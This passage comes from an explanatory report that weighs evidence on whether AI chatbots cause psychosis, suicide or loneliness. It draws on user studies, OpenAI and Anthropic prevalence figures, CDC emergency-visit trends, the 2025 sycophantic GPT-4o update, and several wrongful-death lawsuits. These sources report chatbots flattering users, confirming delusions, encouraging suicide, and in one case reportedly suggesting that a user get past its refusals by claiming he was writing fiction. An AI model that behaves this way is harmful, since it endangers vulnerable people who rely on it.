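Programs classified the posts, with an accuracy of about 90% in tests. Suppose 2% of posts express suicidal thoughts, and the program correctly classifies 90% of posts both with and without such thoughts. It will correctly flag 1.8% of all posts and wrongly flag another 9.8%. Because suicidal posts are rare in this example, about five in six flagged posts would be false alarms. A rise of one percentage point in the share of posts flagged could then come from a change in what people write about, without anyone becoming more suicidal. Someone who joins a companionship forum has more occasions to write about loneliness, and the program may classify a post thanking Replika for relieving loneliness as an expression of it.

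The gap in loneliness may also come more from changes in the comparison groups than from changes in the Replika users. The paper's results appear to show that lonely language barely changed among Replika users (+0.03) but fell by 0.30 to 0.47 in the other groups. Matching could produce such a fall. To match Replika users who are often lonely, researchers have to pick people from forums about films or Alexa who sound unusually lonely. Some of those people were only temporarily lonelier and would soon return to their usual level, so the gap would widen even if Replika had no effect. This explains less of the result for suicidal language, which rose among Replika users (+0.12) and fell in the other groups.

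### Why a life crisis could still explain it

Neither propensity matching nor difference-in-differences accounts for a crisis that begins between the two periods, because matching balances users only on what can be seen in their earlier posts, and difference-in-differences removes only differences that stay constant over time.

Suppose Ruth and Dana write very similar posts until March, when Ruth's father dies. In April Ruth installs Replika and introduces herself on its forum, and for the next year she often writes about being alone. Dana has lost nobody, and her posts stay the same. The analysis would attribute the whole difference to Replika, although Ruth might have written the same things without it. Yuan and colleagues checked that the groups had followed similar trends in the first year, but that check cannot show how the two women's posts would have differed after the death if Ruth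 had never installed Replika.

Some users may already be distressed when they start using chatbots, which makes it harder to tell whether the chatbots harmed them. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that the 18 users interviewed had often turned to AI companions during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. But Folk and Dunn found that major life events such as a breakup or a move did not predict more social use of chatbots. Their participants were ordinary adults, though, and people who join a Replika forum may have more specific reasons for using a chatbot.

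The starting date is also a problem because it marks a person's first post in a Replika forum, not their first use of the app. Some people may have used Replika for months before they posted. Yuan and colleagues mention that the company abruptly removed the app's erotic role-play, which distressed many users. Someone who had been content with her companion until then might have joined a forum to complain. Any despair in her later posts would then reflect the harm of losing the companion rather than the harm of having one.

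Aalto University calls the study one of the first causal examinations of the long-term effects. Yuan and colleagues are more cautious, acknowledging that they cannot rule out the influence of life events they did not measure. For stronger evidence, researchers could recruit people soon after a bereavement or breakup and compare those who then started using a companion app with those who did not. They could also record the date of first use and ask about mood every week or so, since four months or a year is a long interval for tracking an illness that can develop in a few weeks.

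### The missing clinical cohorts

None of these studies followed people through to a diagnosed psychotic illness or a treated suicide attempt. In *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) conclude that the real-world effect of chatbots on young people's suicide risk is unknown, and call for studies that follow users and record outcomes. Nagata and colleagues (September 2026) find that most research on adolescents is cross-sectional, measuring everything at one time. They find no evidence that chatbots directly cause suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

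A cohort study of psychosis would be feasible if it recruited people whom clinicians had already assessed as high-risk. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of light chatbot users and 15% of heavy users in such a study become psychotic within two years. Recruiting about 700 of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A study of the general population would need far more people, because new cases of psychosis are much rarer there.

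Because participants would choose how much to use chatbots, researchers would have to measure symptoms and sleep before heavy use began and keep measuring them as use changed. With participants' permission, they could also collect chat logs and compare the replies people received.

### Benefits, and who gets them

Many users say chatbots help them. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) asked adolescents and young adults whether they had used chatbots for mental health advice. According to AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026), an estimated 19.2% had, up from 13.1% a year earlier, and 91.7% found the advice helpful.

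AJMC notes that chatbots' tendency to affirm people may have raised that figure. User satisfaction is a poor test of safety in particular. For example, Ruth would probably have called the chatbot very helpful in June, when she believed it was decoding her invoices. But most people asking about stress or a quarrel are not in Ruth's position, and it would be odd to dismiss what nine out of ten of them reported. Some of them would otherwise have had no advice.

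Yuan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which companion chatbots reduced loneliness and may have helped to prevent suicide. Some of their own interviewees had become more confident or had rehearsed difficult conversations. One woman said Replika had taught her to stop rushing into decisions. She also said she no longer saw the need for friends, because "I feel like Replika is enough for me." Researchers using a questionnaire could classify her as helped or harmed, depending on which questions they included.

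Buck and Maheux also cite early evidence that mental health programs using generative AI work better than leaving people on a waiting list. Those programs usually have tighter controls and clinical oversight, as Nagata and colleagues point out, so their results do not automatically apply to ChatGPT or Replika.

Reports that a chatbot kept someone alive need the same scrutiny as reports that one contributed to a death. Suicidal crises often pass, and a person who credits the chatbot might have survived by phoning a friend instead. Surveys of users also leave out anyone who died. Still, a person's account of why she did not act on a suicidal thought is evidence, and there is no good reason to accept people's accounts only when they blame the chatbot.

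A chatbot can benefit users on average and still seriously harm a few. Suppose a million people with suicidal thoughts use a chatbot for a year. It saves 30 who would otherwise have died, but ten others die who would have lived without it. Users then have 20 fewer deaths than a similar group of the same size who don't use it. A good cohort study would correctly find that the chatbot lowers the death rate, but that overall result would not show the ten deaths it caused. If all ten were people with psychosis, separate results for that group might reveal the harm. If a safeguard could prevent those ten deaths while still saving the other 30 people, the average benefit would not be a reason to leave it out.

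### From association to general causation

Once epidemiologists have found an association that chance is unlikely to explain, they usually use Austin Bradford Hill's nine viewpoints to judge whether it is causal. Research has found such an association between chatbot use and loneliness. It has not found one for new psychotic illness, because these studies did not measure whether chatbot users develop it more often than similar non-users.

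| Viewpoint | What it asks | Chatbot evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the harm among exposed people? | Odds ratios of about 2 for frequent use among people at psychosis risk, which confounding could explain |
| Consistency | Do different researchers, methods and places find it? | Studies disagree on whether use predicts later distress |
| Specificity | Does the exposure go with one particular harm? | No; the reported harms are varied and all have other causes |
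| Temporality | Does the exposure come first? | Loneliness and use each predict the other |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure bring more harm? | Heavier users fared worse in the trial by Fang and colleagues, but they chose their own hours |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Yes; agreement makes people surer of mistaken beliefs |
| Coherence | Does it fit what else is known about the harm? | Partly; national trends in emergency visits are also relevant |
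| Experiment | Does changing the exposure change the harm? | Trials have changed beliefs and preferences, but have not tested serious illness |
| Analogy | Do similar exposures cause similar harm? | People can reinforce each other's delusions |

Hill did not intend the viewpoints as a checklist with a minimum score. Only temporality is strictly necessary, since a cause has to come before its effect. Specificity carries little weight here, because smoking causes many diseases, each of which also occurs in people who never smoked. The viewpoints also have to be applied to each harm separately. For example, an experiment on people's confidence in a number puzzle supports a mechanism for delusions but is weak evidence about suicide.

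## Company counts, background rates and population trends

Chatbot companies hold the conversations of all their users, including the many who never appear in a hospital record, a newspaper or a support group. OpenAI and Anthropic have published estimates of how often these conversations show signs of trouble. To judge whether the numbers are alarming, we need to know how many people would be ill or suicidal even without chatbots.

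### OpenAI's weekly estimates

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company wrote guides describing each kind of distress, reviewed its definitions with outside experts, and used a detection system to flag conversations that matched them.

| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week, out of 800 million |
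|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The last column uses the figure of 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had announced that month. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* uses the same figure. The groups overlap, and the message share for suicide also includes messages with implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

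OpenAI describes these estimates as initial and warns that small differences in measurement can change them significantly. It also tolerates some false alarms to catch more of the real cases. If 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, it will report 0.07%, and three in seven flagged users will be false alarms. The system would also report 0.07% if the true share were 0.10% and it caught 60% of those users and wrongly flagged 0.01% of everyone else. OpenAI gave no error rates with its estimates, so readers cannot tell which situation is closer to the truth.

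A weekly share also doesn't show how many people are affected in a year. If the same 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly total would be 560,000. If they were different people each week, it would be about 29 million.

ABC7 News also says that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time, but it seems to have misread OpenAI's page. The updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards in 91% of test conversations about self-harm and suicide, which the company had chosen because they were difficult. OpenAI says the error rates in these tests do not represent ordinary use. For ordinary use, it reported only that inadequate replies had fallen by an estimated 65%, which could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

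OpenAI warned that later measurements might not be comparable to earlier ones. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports better scores on difficult test cases but gives no new estimate of how many users are in distress. According to Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026), OpenAI had released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT by October 2026.

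### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic, which makes Claude, examined the chatbot's replies as well as users' distress. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one rated the rest none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. The scale most relevant to delusions, "reality distortion potential", measures whether a conversation could lead the user to false beliefs. A conversation counts as severe on this scale if Claude confirms a delusion or provides fabricated information.

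Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. At those rates, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 of the first kind and 300,000 of the second. In the moderate and severe cases, Claude's most common problem was flattering users by agreeing with them. It rarely invented facts outright.

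OpenAI's 0.07% and Anthropic's 0.076% are similar only by coincidence, because they measure different things. OpenAI's figure is the share of users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, however ChatGPT replied. Anthropic's is the share of conversations in which Claude gave a certain kind of reply, whether or not the user was ill. If one of a user's ten conversations in a week was affected, the user would count fully in OpenAI's figure, but only one of the ten conversations would count in Anthropic's.

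Sharma and colleagues compared the ratings with human ratings and found that more than 95% were within one level. This is a lenient test, because a system that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones. The result therefore gives little indication of how accurate the 0.076% figure is.

In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers also found signs that a distortion had actually occurred, such as a user adopting a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed and then acting on it. They think the true rate is probably higher, because people who act on a false belief may never come back to tell Claude. But they could examine only one conversation at a time, so they could not check whether Claude had persuaded the user or the user had already held the belief.

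### Distress expressed and distress caused

These counts measure what people express to a chatbot and how it replies, but not how much distress the chatbot causes. Many suicidal people also call crisis lines, and their calls are not evidence that the lines made them suicidal.

OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning, 0.15% of users in a week, is not obviously higher than the general level of distress would lead us to expect. Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues, in *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*, cite a survey estimate that 2.9 million Americans aged 12 or over attempted suicide in 2024. That is roughly 1% of the age group that year, or 0.02% in an average week. More people consider or plan suicide than attempt it, and a plan can last for weeks, so OpenAI's figure could reflect distress that exists without chatbots. The comparison is too rough to rule out an effect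 in either direction.

Outsiders can't check the companies' figures because they can't read the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a partial exception. Researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote questions, and Claude answered them about some 250,000 conversations for each group. The researchers received only totals and summaries, after Anthropic had reviewed them and redacted or removed 2–3% of the summaries. Each study used its own random sample, so the researchers could not follow a user over time or find out who later became ill.

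Anthropic also warned its partners that the wording of a question can inflate a count of harms. If the question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will report one even where nothing went wrong.

### How many cases would happen anyway

Suppose 800 million people use a chatbot that has no effect on their mental health. International research suggests that about 27 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year. The expected number among these users is:

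800,000,000 × 27 / 100,000 = 216,000 a year

That is about 18,000 a month. At a worldwide suicide rate of roughly 9 per 100,000 a year, 72,000 of the 800 million users would also die by suicide each year, or about 1,400 a week. Singichetti and colleagues report 48,824 American suicides for 2024, which implies a higher rate of about 14 per 100,000. At that rate, about 2,200 users would die by suicide each week.

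Few of these people will have had long or intimate conversations with a chatbot. But if 1% of users talk to one for hours most nights, about 2,160 of them would have a first psychotic episode each year by coincidence. That is several times the number of people in all the news reports, support-group submissions and patient records discussed earlier. The expected number may be higher, because people who are up all night with a chatbot are probably more likely than other users to be young, lonely and short of sleep.

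The same reasoning applies to chat logs found after a suicide. If one in ten of the 1,400 people who die each week had told the chatbot about their plans, about 7,300 people a year would leave a log that mentions suicide, even if the chatbot had done nothing to encourage them.

However, a published count below 216,000 does not show that chatbots are harmless, because it includes only the few cases that someone noticed and wrote down. Even if chatbots caused 10,000 additional first episodes a year, the total would rise by less than 5%.

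#### Where coincidence stops being a good explanation

Coincidence can be tested against the timing of first episodes as well as their number. In an invented group of 100 people who had a first episode within a year of starting nightly conversations, about 25 would fall ill in each three-month period if the two were unrelated. If 60 fell ill in the first three months, coincidence would be a poor explanation, but reverse causation would still be a good one, because early symptoms might have led people to start the nightly conversations.

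The content of the conversations can help separate these two possibilities. If Ruth asked an ordinary question about invoices and the chatbot was the first to mention a secret code, the chatbot contributed to her later belief in that code. Without the chatbot, she might still have become psychotic that summer, but probably with a different delusion.

Background rates also cannot explain what people do because of a chatbot's reply. The man who had taken several drugs and barely slept for six nights was likely to develop psychosis whatever ChatGPT wrote, but he cited its advice when he refused his antipsychotic.

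### What emergency visits show

If chatbots were making a large share of their users suicidal, national statistics should show it. Singichetti and colleagues, at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), examined 527 million emergency visits made between 2021 and 2025. The table shows how many of every 10,000 visits were for suspected suicide attempts. The figures for girls come from the CDC's *Supplemental Table*.

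| Year | All ages | Ages 12–17 | Girls aged 12–17 | Ages 55–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 16.6 | 99.6 | 146.9 | 8.3 |
| 2022 | 16.0 | 82.9 | 121.1 | 9.3 |
| 2023 | 15.8 | 78.2 | 114.2 | 9.7 |
| 2024 | 15.3 | 73.3 | 106.2 | 9.4 |
| 2025 | 15.5 | 78.9 | 114.2 | 9.6 |

From 2021 to 2025, the share of visits for suspected attempts fell by 7.0% overall, 10.7% among females and 20.8% among adolescents. The overall share fell because people made more visits for other reasons. The number of suspected attempts hardly changed, averaging 13,668 a month in 2021 and 13,889 in 2025. Among adolescents, the number also fell, from 3,800 to 3,295 a month.

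About four-fifths of the adolescent decline had happened by 2022, and ChatGPT didn't launch until 30 November of that year. Adolescent attempts had also been unusually high during the pandemic, so starting from 2021 makes the decline look larger. Between 2022 and 2025, the adolescent share fell by only about 5%.

The share of adolescents' visits that involved suspected suicide attempts rose by nearly 8% between 2024 and 2025, when reports of chatbot harm were increasing. This is weak evidence that chatbots cause harm, because the number of suspected attempts rose by only about 2%, and most of the change in the share came from fewer visits for other reasons. The share also rose among children aged 11 and under, who presumably use chatbots less.

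#### How large an effect the figures could hide

Since 2022 the adolescent share has moved by 5–8% each year, up or down, for reasons nobody has fully explained. An effect of chatbots smaller than about 5% would therefore be hard to see. In these hospitals alone, 5% is about 2,000 adolescent visits a year. If exposed teenagers otherwise have an average risk, the effect on the total is:

rise in attempts = share of teenagers exposed × (relative risk − 1)

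Relative risk is a group's risk with the exposure divided by its risk without it. The 60% in the table is roughly the share of American teenagers who said in Hinduja and Patchin's survey that they had ever used a chatbot. The other figures are invented.

| Teenagers affected | Their risk | Rise in all attempts | Likely to stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Doubles | 60% | Yes |
| 60% | Rises by 5% | 3% | No |
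| 1% | Triples | 2% | No |
| 0.1% | Becomes 20 times as high | 1.9% | No |

The CDC figures are strong evidence against the effect in the first row. If chatbots had had that effect, something else would have had to cut attempts by about 40% in three years for the adolescent share to fall by 5%. Other changes could easily have offset a smaller effect. Singichetti and colleagues suggest that teenagers felt less cut off from others as the pandemic eased, and that prevention work may have helped.

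The figures are even less informative about rare deaths. If chatbots caused 100 of the 48,824 American suicides in 2024, that would be 0.2% of the total. The CDC data also omit psychosis and any suicide attempts not treated in an emergency department.

### Four days of a more flattering ChatGPT

A natural experiment is an event that changes people's exposure for reasons unrelated to their health. One occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI accidentally made GPT-4o more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company thinks several changes together caused this, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

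OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Comparing the days before, during and after the update would avoid much of the confounding that affects surveys, because users did not choose to receive it.

Any effect would be hard to detect because the exposure lasted only four days. If 800 million people had been using ChatGPT, about 2,400 would have had a first psychotic episode in that time anyway. A 10% increase would add about 240 cases worldwide. A health service covering 1.35 million people would normally see one first episode a day, so no single service could detect that increase. Delusions can also take weeks to develop, and by then the update had been withdrawn.

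Changes in what users wrote would be easier to detect. But Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress. If OpenAI still has conversations from that month, it could run its current detection system on them and compare GPT-4o users with users of its other models.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test of the update on a small number of users before the launch. Such tests normally assign users at random, so this one may have been a true experiment on sycophancy. Ratings and usage seemed good, and OpenAI launched the update even though some testers felt the model was slightly off. The company does not describe measuring health outcomes.

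Emotional reliance on GPT-4o had also begun before the four days. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analysed 137,154 posts from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, and about becoming attached to it, began to rise almost immediately after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024. Their monitoring method could have detected the rise by that October. The posts reflect what users chose to write about and do not measure how many were ill. Dai and colleagues also did not carry out the further checks a causal claim would need.

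GPT-4o's ordinary behaviour over 15 months may matter more than the faulty update. Many of the onset dates that Morrin and colleagues collected fall well after the update's rollback, which would fit this explanation. But Sharma and colleagues found that potentially distorting conversations also became more common in feedback from Claude users, particularly after May 2025. The GPT-4o update did not change Claude, so a wider change in how people used chatbots, or in which users sent feedback, may explain part of both patterns.

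### Taking a chatbot away

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the company temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying customers after users protested, then ended developers' access in February 2026. If GPT-4o had been causing delusions, new cases should have become rarer after August, at least among people who did not pay to get it back.

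But losing a chatbot can also cause distress. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes users who mourned GPT-4o as a friend, one of whom wrote, "I am in full grief mode today." *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) found that posts mentioning mental health problems rose from four (0.13% of the total) to 63 (0.65%) after the company removed erotic role-play. In 32 of 100 manually checked posts about serious problems, the writer blamed changes in their Replika.

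*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 disruptions on 19 platforms using an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and checks whether the data depart from it on a known date. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts on Reddit increased immediately after the disruptions. Suicidal expression increased more when a change removed more of what had sustained the relationship. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) used the same method to study mood and topics on a forum for people with AI partners around GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025.

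These studies measure the effect of losing a chatbot, not the effect of using one. After GPT-4o's removal, grief among existing users might hide a fall in new delusions. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing people who first used ChatGPT shortly before the removal with people who started shortly after, since the second group had no GPT-4o companion to lose. They would need start dates and model versions from OpenAI and diagnoses from health services, linked with users' consent. The published analyses of these events use forum posts, not diagnoses, hospital visits or deaths.

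Character.AI's restriction on minors may be the most promising of these events to study because it applied only to users under 18. In October 2025, after legal and regulatory pressure, the company said minors would lose open-ended chat by late November, as Do and colleagues report. Seventeen-year-olds lost access, while 18-year-olds, whose lives are otherwise similar, kept it. If suicide attempts then fell among 17-year-olds compared with 18-year-olds, the restriction would be a plausible reason.

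The CDC's age groups divide at 18, but its published figures end in December 2025, about a month after the deadline. Figures for 2026, by single year of age, would allow a proper comparison. Researchers would also need to know how many 17-year-olds had used the app, how many lied about their age to stay, and how many moved to another chatbot. Even then, the effect might be too small to detect. If 5% of 17-year-olds had used the app heavily and losing access cut their risk by a fifth, attempts in the whole age group would fall by about 1%.

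## Deaths and injuries examined in lawsuits

A court can examine a single death, whereas even a hundred deaths caused by chatbots would be too few to detect in national statistics. A lawsuit also lets a family's lawyers demand the company's records, which researchers cannot do. Little of what the lawyers have obtained is public so far. By late October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* still described the question as open on 1 December.

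### How a lawsuit produces evidence

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiffs set out what they believe happened, without having to prove it yet. If the company asks the judge to dismiss the case, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true when deciding that request, so a ruling that the case may proceed does not confirm them. The company then files an answer, in which it disputes the allegations and lists its defences.

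In discovery, the next stage, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. The family's lawyers can ask for the full chat log, the version of the model that produced each reply, and employees' messages to each other about the risks. The company can ask for medical, school and phone records, and will search them for other causes of the harm. Much of this material stays confidential unless one side relies on it in court.

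Until then, the public mostly sees the passages the plaintiffs chose to quote. If Ruth's log has 4,000 messages and her lawyers quote 30, a reader cannot tell whether those 30 are typical or what she had asked for just before them, even if every quotation is accurate. A company that responds by counting its chatbot's good replies is also being selective.

| Person | Chatbot | Use before the death | Vulnerability known beforehand | Case in early December 2026 |
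|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer III, 14, Florida | Character.AI | About ten months | Mild Asperger's syndrome | Settled and dismissed |
| Adam Raine, 16, California | ChatGPT | About seven months | Years of suicidal thoughts, according to OpenAI | Pending |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, and his mother Suzanne Adams, 83, Connecticut | ChatGPT (used by Soelberg) | Hundreds of hours over several months, as alleged | Soelberg's mental illness | Two suits pending |
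| Mathias Habib, 15, Lebanon | ChatGPT | Since 2023, with three months of philosophical conversations | None, according to his family's lawyers | Pending |

### Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer died by suicide in February 2024. He had been using Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters, since April 2023, and he spoke mostly to one based on a heroine from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that he died as a result of long and intimate exchanges with the app's characters (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

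According to the complaint, he withdrew from his family, gave up basketball and slept too little as his use grew. Garcia told the New York Times that he had a childhood diagnosis of mild Asperger's syndrome but no serious mental health problems before he found the app. After he had used it for months, a therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. This timing is consistent with Garcia's account that the app made him ill, but also with a developing illness that made a fictional companion more attractive. His parents had taken his phone away a few days before he died, so distress at losing the character may also have contributed.

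The quoted messages are inconsistent. When the 14-year-old mentioned suicide, the character replied in role that he must not talk like that and that she would not let him hurt himself. On another occasion, the complaint alleges, the character asked whether he had a plan and told him that his doubts about it were no reason not to go through with it. In the last exchange, he wrote of coming home to her and the character urged him to. Readers who know that he then died will take "home" to mean death, but the program may only have been continuing a love story. That possibility affects how much blame the company deserves, but it matters much less for causation, which depends on how the boy understood the words.

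None of the quoted replies included a crisis line. When Garcia sued, eight months after his death, the company announced that it had added a pop-up directing users to one.

Character.AI also said that he had rewritten some of the character's replies himself, including the most sexually explicit ones. The app allowed users to do this. A complete log can therefore be misleading unless it records who wrote each line, and only the company is likely to have that record. Character.AI's main legal defence was that the characters' output was protected speech. In May 2025, a judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground. Google said it had played no part in designing the app. No court went on to examine whether the conversations caused his death.

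### Adam Raine

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. His parents claim that over those months the chatbot went from homework assistant to confidant and encouraged him to take his life, according to Courthouse News' *'Suicide coach'* (2025). They sued OpenAI for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product. Their lawyers say they will prove that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market to make money (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*).

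The complaint and OpenAI's answer, filed in November 2025, both cite counts from the same log. The parents' lawyers say that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's own system flagged 377 messages for self-harm. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

These counts are compatible because a reply that gives a suicide hotline number also mentions suicide, so some of the 1,275 mentions are probably also among the 100 referrals. Neither count shows what else each reply said, and a reply can recommend a hotline and still go along with the user's plan. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt and offered to draft a note to them. If those passages are accurate, the earlier referrals did not make them safe. The parents also allege that ChatGPT suggested he could get around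 its refusals by saying he was writing fiction.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its answer to the lawsuit, it says that, to the extent anything can be called the cause, it was his "misuse" of the product. The company's terms forbid anyone under 18 to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and anyone at all to use it for self-harm. OpenAI also says that Adam had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, that he told ChatGPT people had ignored his pleas for help, and that he reported taking more of a medicine that carries a warning about suicidal thoughts in young people. The family's lawyer responded that OpenAI had no explanation for the last hours of the conversation.

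Even if OpenAI's account of his history is right, ChatGPT may have made his suicidal thoughts worse. The chat transcripts would be more useful for judging this than either side's totals. A psychiatrist could read them chronologically and check whether his thoughts became more frequent or more definite after particular replies. She could then compare this pattern with any diaries, medical notes or messages to friends from before September 2024. The public cannot do this because OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal.

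The parents also claim that OpenAI could have made the chatbot respond more safely. Their complaint alleges that the company already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). On the day they sued, OpenAI published a post promising better safeguards and acknowledging that the existing ones could become less reliable in long conversations. This acknowledgment supports the family's claim that the product had a known weakness, but it doesn't show whether Adam would have lived without that weakness.

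### Stein-Erik Soelberg and Suzanne Adams

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and then himself at the home they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut, according to police statements reported by Fortune (2025). His mother took no part in his conversations with the chatbot, so her death is one of the few in this litigation in which the person who died was not the user.

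Adams's estate, through a bank acting as its executor, sued in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. About three weeks later, Soelberg's estate filed a federal suit alleging that the chatbot validated his belief that his mother was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

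Hagens Berman, the law firm for Soelberg's estate, alleges that he spent hundreds of hours with ChatGPT in the preceding months. It also refers to delusions "related to his mental illness" and to a delusional world that he was more than ready to believe. This description best fits a claim that ChatGPT worsened an existing illness or changed the content of his delusions, since the estate does not claim that he was well before he used it. The content could have been decisive, because his mother might have lived if he had been just as ill but afraid of strangers instead.

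More of this log is public than in most cases, because Soelberg posted videos of himself scrolling through it. According to the Associated Press, the videos show the chatbot telling him that he was not mentally ill and that people were conspiring against him. They show no discussion of killing his mother or himself. Adams's estate says that OpenAI declined to give it the rest of the log. Soelberg, who had delusions, also chose which parts to post, and he presumably liked those replies.

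The Adams estate alleges that ChatGPT never suggested Soelberg speak to a mental health professional. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had encouraged him to contact outside professionals, and the Wall Street Journal found a public exchange in which it told him to call emergency services because he believed he had been poisoned. These accounts could both be accurate. But that advice treated the poisoning as real, so it was at best a weak safeguard.

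OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the filings. It later asked the court to dismiss or pause the federal suit. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, ruling that the state cases would not resolve all the claims, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

### Three suits from 2026

In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide, as Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports. The daughter confided in ChatGPT the night she died, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. The timing means the conversation could have contributed to her death, but it could also be a coincidence. The case will depend on what ChatGPT replied and whether a different reply could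 have prevented her death that night.

A disabled California man with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt filed a lawsuit in July. He had told GPT-4o about his delusions, and he alleges that it deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*; Carroll (2026), *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*).

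His diagnosis gives OpenAI an alternative explanation, since bipolar disorder can cause both delusions and suicide attempts on its own. But it could also allow a comparison that the other cases lack. If his records showed five manic episodes before he used ChatGPT, all of similar severity and none with a suicide attempt, an attempt in the sixth, after weeks of encouragement, would be harder to attribute to the illness alone. If he had attempted suicide in earlier episodes too, the chatbot's contribution would be much less clear. He can also testify about what he believed after each reply, although his memory of a manic episode may be poor.

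#### Mathias Habib

The October suit concerns Mathias Habib, a boy from Rabieh, Lebanon, who died by suicide in April 2026. He had no known vulnerability apart from his age. His family's lawyers, in Tech Justice Law (2026), describe him as a healthy 15-year-old at the top of his class, and say that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. The lack of known problems is limited evidence that he had none, because teenagers often hide suicidal thoughts from their families.

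He had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. According to the complaint, as reported in The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and introduced dark existential ideas after he mentioned a book about the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius. The complaint says that in late March he began to express suicidal thoughts and asked whether he should act on them. It alleges that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert anyone, and wrote admiringly of how ancient philosophers had died. The suit also alleges that in April ChatGPT helped him, at his request, schedule social media posts to appear after his death.

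The lawyers say that ChatGPT led him into these conversations "unprompted", but in the complaint's account, he had already raised Stoicism by mentioning the book. The full log should show how far the chatbot went beyond what he asked. His father told KQED that "eudaimonia", a Greek word for a flourishing life, and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. On the back of a painting, Mathias had written that the flourishing mind suffers in the presence of man. This is reasonable evidence that the conversations affected how he described his unhappiness, but he could have been unhappy already.

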